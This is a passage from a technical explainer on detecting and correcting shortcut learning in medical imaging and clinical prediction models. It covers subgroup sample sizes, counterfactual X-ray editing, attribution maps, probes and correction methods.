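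Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without retraining it, at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per hospital stay, but 0.62 when they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The first method uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, which can only be identified afterwards. With the second method, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues.

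### How many patients a subgroup needs

Subgroup testing means measuring a model's performance separately for different kinds of patient. It can rule out the possibility that a good average comes from easy or common cases, as it did in detecting collapsed lungs, where patients with chest drains raised the average. It doesn't work when nobody has recorded which patients belong to the relevant subgroup, and the results are often inconclusive because the subgroup is too small.

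Suppose a system detects 35 of 50 diseased patients in a subgroup, a sensitivity of 70%. If $p$ is the measured sensitivity and $n$ the number of diseased patients, the usual 95% confidence interval extends on either side of $p$ by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{50}} \approx 0.13.$$

The true sensitivity could therefore plausibly be from 57% to 83%. Adding healthy patients does not narrow this range. Narrowing it to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 320 diseased patients. If 2% of people have the disease, finding that many means testing about 16,000 people.

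Comparing two subgroups is even harder, because both measurements are uncertain. If each subgroup has 50 diseased patients and the true sensitivity is 70% in both, the measured sensitivities could differ by 18 points by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60%, a tester needs about 350 diseased patients per subgroup, counting each patient once regardless of how many images they have.

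Large differences can still show up in small samples. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the second Epic model detected 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its margin of error is also about 13 points, but this is far too small to explain the 32-point gap. The model ranked the younger patients better (AUC 0.87 against 0.75), so its low sensitivity in that group came from applying the same alert threshold to patients with lower scores.

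A published confidence interval can understate the uncertainty in a result. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.04 for patients admitted from obstetrics, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05, based on a single patient with sepsis. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the same patients, which cannot show how the model would have scored a different patient with sepsis. Under another definition, again with only one case, the AUC was 0.80.

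### Searching for weak subgroups

When nobody knows which subgroups matter, a program can look for them. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, first passes the test images through a separate network trained on images and their captions, which gives similar features to images that look alike. It then groups images that have similar features and labels and get similar answers from the system under test. A group with many wrong answers may indicate a weakness. Because the network also handles text, Domino can suggest a description of what the images in a group have in common.

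Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, a method for finding subgroups on which a model performs poorly, in 1,235 settings where such subgroups were known to exist. Domino identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that finds no such subgroups is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

It is also easy to find a weakness that does not exist. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 70% for every kind of patient, and a program divides 1,000 diseased patients into 20 groups of 50. By chance alone, the worst group will typically have a measured sensitivity of about 58%. Testers can guard against this by searching for weaknesses in one half of the data and measuring any they find in the other half. If a weakness was due to chance, it will usually disappear.

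Domino also depends on the separate network, which may not represent a faint medical sign, and it works only if the system makes errors on the test set. If every diseased patient in the test set has a chest drain and no healthy patient does, a system that detects only drains makes no mistakes, and no method of sorting the images will reveal the problem.

### Adding disease to an X-ray

A counterfactual edit can create the missing cases. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) takes a real chest X-ray and a short text request, such as "right upper lobe mass", and adds that finding. It is designed to leave everything else unchanged. It adds random noise to the X-ray, then removes the noise step by step, guided by the text. The tool combines an existing chest X-ray generator with an existing image editor and needed no further training.

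Cooke and colleagues suspected that systems trained to detect many diseases at once use one disease as a sign of another. Sick people often have several findings together, so a network can score well on tests of ordinary patients by learning what a generally unwell patient looks like. To check for this, the researchers added one of six conditions to X-rays with no reported findings and measured how four existing systems' scores for the other five changed.

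All four systems gave higher scores to conditions that the researchers had not requested. To compare systems, Cooke and colleagues expressed each score as a percentile of that system's scores for the whole collection. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs moved by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 points. If most scores are close together, a small change in probability can produce a large change in percentile, so these figures do not show how many diagnoses would change.

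They then trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing network trained only on real NIH images.

| Finding | NIH | Stanford | Alicante, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.84 → 0.85 |
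| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | not tested | 0.80 → 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.86 → 0.85 |

The gains at Stanford and Alicante are smaller but more informative, since neither hospital supplied training images. They were also measured on real X-rays, so the network cannot have achieved them just by getting used to edited ones. However, the older network came from a public library and was trained differently, which could explain some of the gains. Ark+, which learned from far more data, still did better in Alicante on five of the six findings.

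In the editing test, the new network relied much less on unrelated findings. It had also acquired a milder fault in the opposite direction, tending to underrate one condition when another was present. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to having edited each training image to add only one condition. Training on images with several added conditions might correct it.

### Did the edit change something else?

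An edit is informative only if it changes what the tester meant to change. To check this, a radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing what Cooke and colleagues had requested. They judged 93% realistic and found the requested condition in 89% to 99% of the images for the six conditions used in the experiments. The researchers dropped two other conditions, emphysema and lung nodules, because RoentMod added them less reliably.

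For most other requested conditions, the readers also found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of images. When the request was for fluid in the lungs, they found one in 92%, which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes both. A system that raises its score for an enlarged heart after such an edit may therefore be right, so Cooke and colleagues compared the systems' predictions with how often the readers had found each condition. They also used these rates as labels in training.

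Invisible changes are a harder problem. Editing might leave a faint texture across the image, and a network could react to that texture instead of the added disease. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that their readers saw no unedited X-rays, so nobody knows how many of those the readers would have called unrealistic.

The results are mixed on whether the models were reacting to traces left by the editing. Ark+ reacted much more to an added mass than to other additions, which a texture common to all edits would not explain. But both Ark+ and ElixrB tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the researchers had added. The models may have been relying on a shortcut, detecting fluid that RoentMod had also drawn, or reacting to a haze left by the editing.

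A null edit, in which the tester runs the X-ray through the same process but requests no disease, would help to separate these explanations. If the scores still rise, the editing is at least partly responsible. Testers can also train a small network to distinguish null edits from untouched images, since success would show that the process leaves a trace. They can avoid editing altogether by finding natural pairs, such as video frames in which a surgeon's instruments moved but the background did not.

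### Choosing a test

If the tester already suspects a particular signal, such as a drain or a scanner:

1. Count the test cases in which the signal and the label disagree, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one.
2. If there are enough of both for a useful margin of error, score the system separately on cases with and without the signal.
3. If there are too few, collect more or create them by editing. Include null edits, and have experts check the results without knowing what was requested.
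4. If the signal identifies a person, hospital or period, use the matching grouped split.

If the tester has no particular suspicion:

1. Group the data by every unit that the intended use will change, which usually means at least the patient and the hospital.
2. Withhold the evidence that should decide the answer, such as the image in a medical question, and see how much of the score remains.
3. Test at outside hospitals that differ in how they select, scan and treat patients. Five similar hospitals are less useful than two very different ones.
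4. Write down when each piece of information enters the record, and score only predictions made early enough to help.
5. Search half of the test data for weak subgroups and confirm any finding in the other half. A confirmed weakness usually suggests a signal, which the tester can then examine by the first procedure.

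## Detecting failures by examining the model

A developer with access to the network's internals can examine how it produces its answers as well as check them. Some methods show which parts of an image raised the score, and others identify what the network's features represent. The developer can also weaken a suspected signal inside the network and measure how its errors change. A hospital that has bought a product without access to its internals usually can't do any of this.

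### Attribution maps

An attribution map is a picture of which parts of an input most influenced a model's output. One way to compute it, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's score and divides it up backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the share of unit $j$, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

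Suppose an X-ray gets a disease score of 10, with 8 from unit A and 2 from unit B. Three quarters of A's input came from a hospital tag in the corner and a quarter from the lungs, while all of B's came from the lungs. The tag then receives 6 and the lungs receive 2 + 2 = 4, so the tag would look brighter than the lungs. The shares always add up to the score.

A map explains only one answer. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which examines many maps at once. It groups the maps by similarity, and a person then looks at each group. The best-known discovery from this work was an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The map for an image without the tag may look sensible, so someone who checked only that map could miss the problem.

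*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) demonstrates the method on handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. The maps for the zeros fell into two clear groups, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape.

Saliency maps show where a signal is but not what it is. A bright patch over the lung could come from pneumonia or from the texture that a scanner leaves across the whole image.

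### When nobody suspects the signal

The horse example suggests that maps can reveal shortcuts nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

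Because they had planted the signals, they could check what each network relied on. They added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these moved to the linked class, they counted the network as reliant on the signal. If fewer than 10% moved for any signal and class, they counted it as normal. They then compared the two kinds of network in three situations:

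- The user knows the signal and looks at images that contain it. Attribution maps picked out the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.
- The user doesn't know the signal and has only images without it. No method could reliably distinguish a reliant network from a normal one.
- The network is normal, but the image contains the signal. Attribution maps sometimes wrongly suggested that the network was using it.

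They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether a dog classifier was ready for use. Some saw attribution maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible spurious signals. The only type that helped people who had been warned measured the network's response to a named concept, such as stripes, and it helped only with visible signals.

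The second situation is harder than much real use, because a signal that is common in the training data will usually appear in some of the images a developer checks, as the copyright tag did. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals, and proposes a common scale for comparing explanations. But the study with people suggests that even an informative map may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

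Maps are therefore more useful for checking whether a network uses a suspected signal than for discovering signals nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain the suspected signal, for the class linked to it. Given the false alarms, a developer should also compute the same maps for a network known not to use the signal.

### What a probe can read

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from another model's activations. It can show that a disease model encodes a patient's sex, but not that the model uses this information to calculate the disease score.

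*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained on 10,000 chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. In one training set, the women had fluid and the men did not, with only 50 exceptions. In another, fluid was equally common in both sexes. The network trained on the first set was right for only 26% of patients in its worst group, far below the balanced network. Yet a probe could read sex from both networks almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one. With a different network design the gap was wider (0.877 against 0.758), so the probe did provide some information about the bias.

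Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found an even clearer case. They trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using images in which stroke thickness matched the correct group 95% of the time. Balancing the data raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.97 on images where this link was reversed. But a simple classifier could still predict thickness from the features for the digit, with 84% accuracy compared with 80% before balancing.

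A probe that fails is not conclusive either, because a more complex one might succeed.

To get closer to use, a developer can measure whether the score responds to the property. The usual tool is a concept activation vector, a direction $v$ in the space of features that separates images with the signal from images without it. If $a$ is the list of features for an image and $f(a)$ the score, the sensitivity is

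$$S=\nabla f(a)\cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score changes as the features move along $v$. For a score of $w_1h_1+w_2h_2$, where $h_2$ encodes sex, it is simply $w_2$. Delzer and Bender explain that the images used to find $v$ should normally come from a single class. Otherwise the direction will mix the signal with the disease.

Low sensitivity along one direction does not show that a network is unbiased. When Achara and colleagues removed the direction for the sensitive attribute, such as sex, from their biased networks, classification performance did not change. A network can encode the same property in several ways, and a probe may find one that the network's score doesn't depend on.

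### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing goes further by changing how strongly a model encodes an attribute and measuring whether its errors across groups change too. For age, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Train several versions of the model that encode age more or less strongly.
2. Use a probe to measure how well each version encodes age.
3. Measure the gap in errors between older and younger patients, along with overall accuracy.
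4. Check whether the gap grows and shrinks with the encoding.

One way to weaken the encoding is adversarial training, which Müller and Berens include in their comparison. A second classifier tries to predict age from the features, and the network trains to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{age}},$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a prediction error. The minus sign rewards features from which age is hard to predict, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. A plus sign would encourage the network to encode age more strongly.

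Here are invented results for two systems that start with the same gap in sensitivity:

| How well a probe reads age (AUC) | Gap, system 1 | Gap, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12 points | 12 points |
| 0.80 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 0.65 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 0.55 | 2 points | 11 points |

System 1 probably uses age in a way that causes the gap. The gap hardly changes in system 2, so the developer should look for another cause, such as fainter signs of disease in one group.

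Overall accuracy matters because training that weakens the encoding of age can also damage the features used to identify the disease, which might shrink the gap by making the system worse for everyone. Retrained copies of a network also differ by chance, so the test needs several copies at each strength of encoding. It also requires age labels and the ability to retrain the model, so usually only the developer can run it.

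### Comparing attribution maps across models

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025, turns attribution maps into a statistical test. To check whether a network that detects fluid around the lungs relies on signs of the patient's sex, OSCAR also uses a reference network trained on balanced data to detect fluid and a network that predicts sex.

1. Compute an attribution map from each of the three networks for every test image.
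2. Divide the images into the same blocks, average the attribution in each block, and rank the blocks from most to least important.
3. For each network, take the median rank of each block across all the images.
4. Measure how closely the ranking of the audited network matches that of the sex network, after accounting for what both share with the reference network.

The last step is a partial correlation. If $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the audited network and the sex network, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ are their correlations with the reference network, it equals

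$$\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose $r_{TB}=0.8$ and $r_{SB}=0.6$, perhaps because all three networks rank the middle of the chest highly. If $r_{TS}=0.48$, the result is 0, since the reference network explains all the agreement. If $r_{TS}=0.8$, the result is 0.67, so the audited network shares something with the sex network that the reference network lacks.

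For networks trained on strongly biased data, the partial correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 on chest X-rays. It was 0.89 on brain scans, where the task was to detect Alzheimer's disease and the signal was again sex. It was 0.85 to 0.97 on photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour and the signal was gender. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the faces.

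OSCAR assumes that the images are roughly aligned, so that a block covers the same part of the body in each. It does not require the reference network to be free of shortcuts, but the result is only as reliable as the comparison with that network. Two networks can also use the same block for different reasons, so a high correlation does not prove that there is a shortcut. Anyone with the labels to train the extra networks can already measure accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease, but OSCAR adds a map of where the shared signal seems to be.

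### Several patterns in one dataset

Because OSCAR combines all the images into one ranking, it can miss a signal that appears in different places in different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version that keeps a separate result for each image. For each image, one map shows the blocks that support agreement with the attribute network, and another shows the blocks that support agreement with the reference network. A program then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and an image can belong partly to several.

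The researchers tested this on faces, chest X-rays, lymph-node slides, skin lesions and birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In each training set, they planted a strong link between the label and one attribute. On the chest X-rays, the patterns linked to sex were concentrated around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while those linked to the disease covered the lungs.

The patterns also helped to find mistakes. The researchers measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half. The top 20% of the ranking contained well over 20% of the errors, so a person with limited time could check those images first.

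The "multiple shortcuts" in this method are different spatial patterns linked to one attribute that the researchers had already labelled. To investigate a second attribute, such as the scanner, they would have to repeat the whole procedure. The maps also need careful reading, because a block counts as support when both networks rank it higher than expected or when both rank it lower. A block can therefore appear on the map even if neither network gives it much importance.

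### Correction as a test of the diagnosis

If a network relies on a signal, removing that signal should improve its answers in cases where the signal misleads. Achara and colleagues tried this by using OSCAR's maps to weaken features from blocks linked to the attribute and strengthen those linked to the task. As a control, they shuffled the maps so that the changes fell in the wrong places. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

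| Images and network | No correction | OSCAR's map | Shuffled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is strong evidence that the network relied on something the map had identified. On the chest X-rays, the correction helped little, although the partial correlation was high. This may be because signs of sex are spread across the whole image and overlap with the disease.

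The 2026 version had similarly mixed results. On chest X-rays, it reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 12.8 percentage points in one type of network and by only 0.1 in another. Both figures come from suppressing the signal and amplifying the task together, so they don't isolate the effect of suppression. On the slides and skin lesions, suppression alone did not reliably reduce the gap.

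Müller and Berens corrected networks during training instead. They trained chest X-ray networks on data in which sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of images, then tested them on data without this link and on data with the link reversed. One method, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often. Most of the other methods split the features into two lists, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for sex, and add a penalty $\lambda D(z_1,z_2)$ that is meant to keep the lists independent. These methods differ in how they calculate $D$.

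| Correction | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |

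Rebalancing raised the AUC by 0.09 on the test where sex was uninformative and by 0.38 on the test where it was misleading. This difference supports the diagnosis, because a general improvement would have raised both scores by similar amounts. Without such a comparison, a better score after a correction could have other causes, as with TWIX.

Distance correlation brought almost no improvement, but the last column shows that sex was still fairly easy to predict from the disease features, so the correction had not removed it. A developer who had tried only this method might have concluded that sex was not the problem. A probe is useful here because it tests whether the signal is gone, and a failed correction is evidence against the diagnosis only if it is.

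Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy failed because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that it compares the overall distributions of the two lists, which are identical if one list is a copy of the other. The penalty can therefore be close to zero even when both lists contain the same information.

The researchers recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, but on the chest X-rays the combination was no better than rebalancing alone, given the variation between training runs. It helped on eye scans with an artificial signal, where the AUC with the link reversed was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone.

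### Few exceptions and no group labels

Rebalancing requires a label for the suspected signal on every training image, and enough images that break the link between the signal and the class. Delzer and Bender studied cases where both are scarce. They used five kinds of image, most of them in two versions with 1,000 images each. In one version of Camelyon, the lymph-node slides, 98% of the tumour images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy ones from another. Each rare combination of hospital and diagnosis had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. The uncorrected network correctly classified 99% of the validation images but 55.3% of a balanced test set.

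They compared five corrections:

- DFR retrains the last layer on a small balanced set.
- Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC finds the direction that encodes the signal and removes it from the features.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- CFKD edits an image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

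The table shows accuracy for some of the datasets, averaged over the four combinations of class and signal. All the methods except CFKD used the true group labels.

| Images | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, two rare groups | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
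| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine comparisons. Bender helped to develop it, and its teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, so it also had outside help. CFKD and RR-ClArC, the two most successful methods overall, failed on the second row, where the other three gained about six percentage points. The signal was the same hospital difference as in the first row, so a single failed correction is weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on a signal.

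The researchers then replaced the true labels with labels from SpRAy, the method behind the horse discovery. SpRAy gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand, knowing which signal they were looking for. In the photographs of smiling faces, the signal was how bold a watermark was. SpRAy put 30 images in one of the rare groups, but only six belonged there. In other cases, it grouped slides by a black bar across some images and faces by background colour. These could be real shortcuts, but nobody had labels to check them against.

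With SpRAy's labels, the accuracy of RR-ClArC on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. This was partly because it was hard to choose between versions of the corrected network, as their validation scores barely predicted their performance on the test images. In the other datasets, a rare group had only two validation images, so a poor version could get both right by luck.

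Even after a developer successfully removes one misleading signal, a network may rely on another. Müller and Berens cite a collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source. Networks trained on it could use left and right markers, other annotations or image borders to identify those cases.
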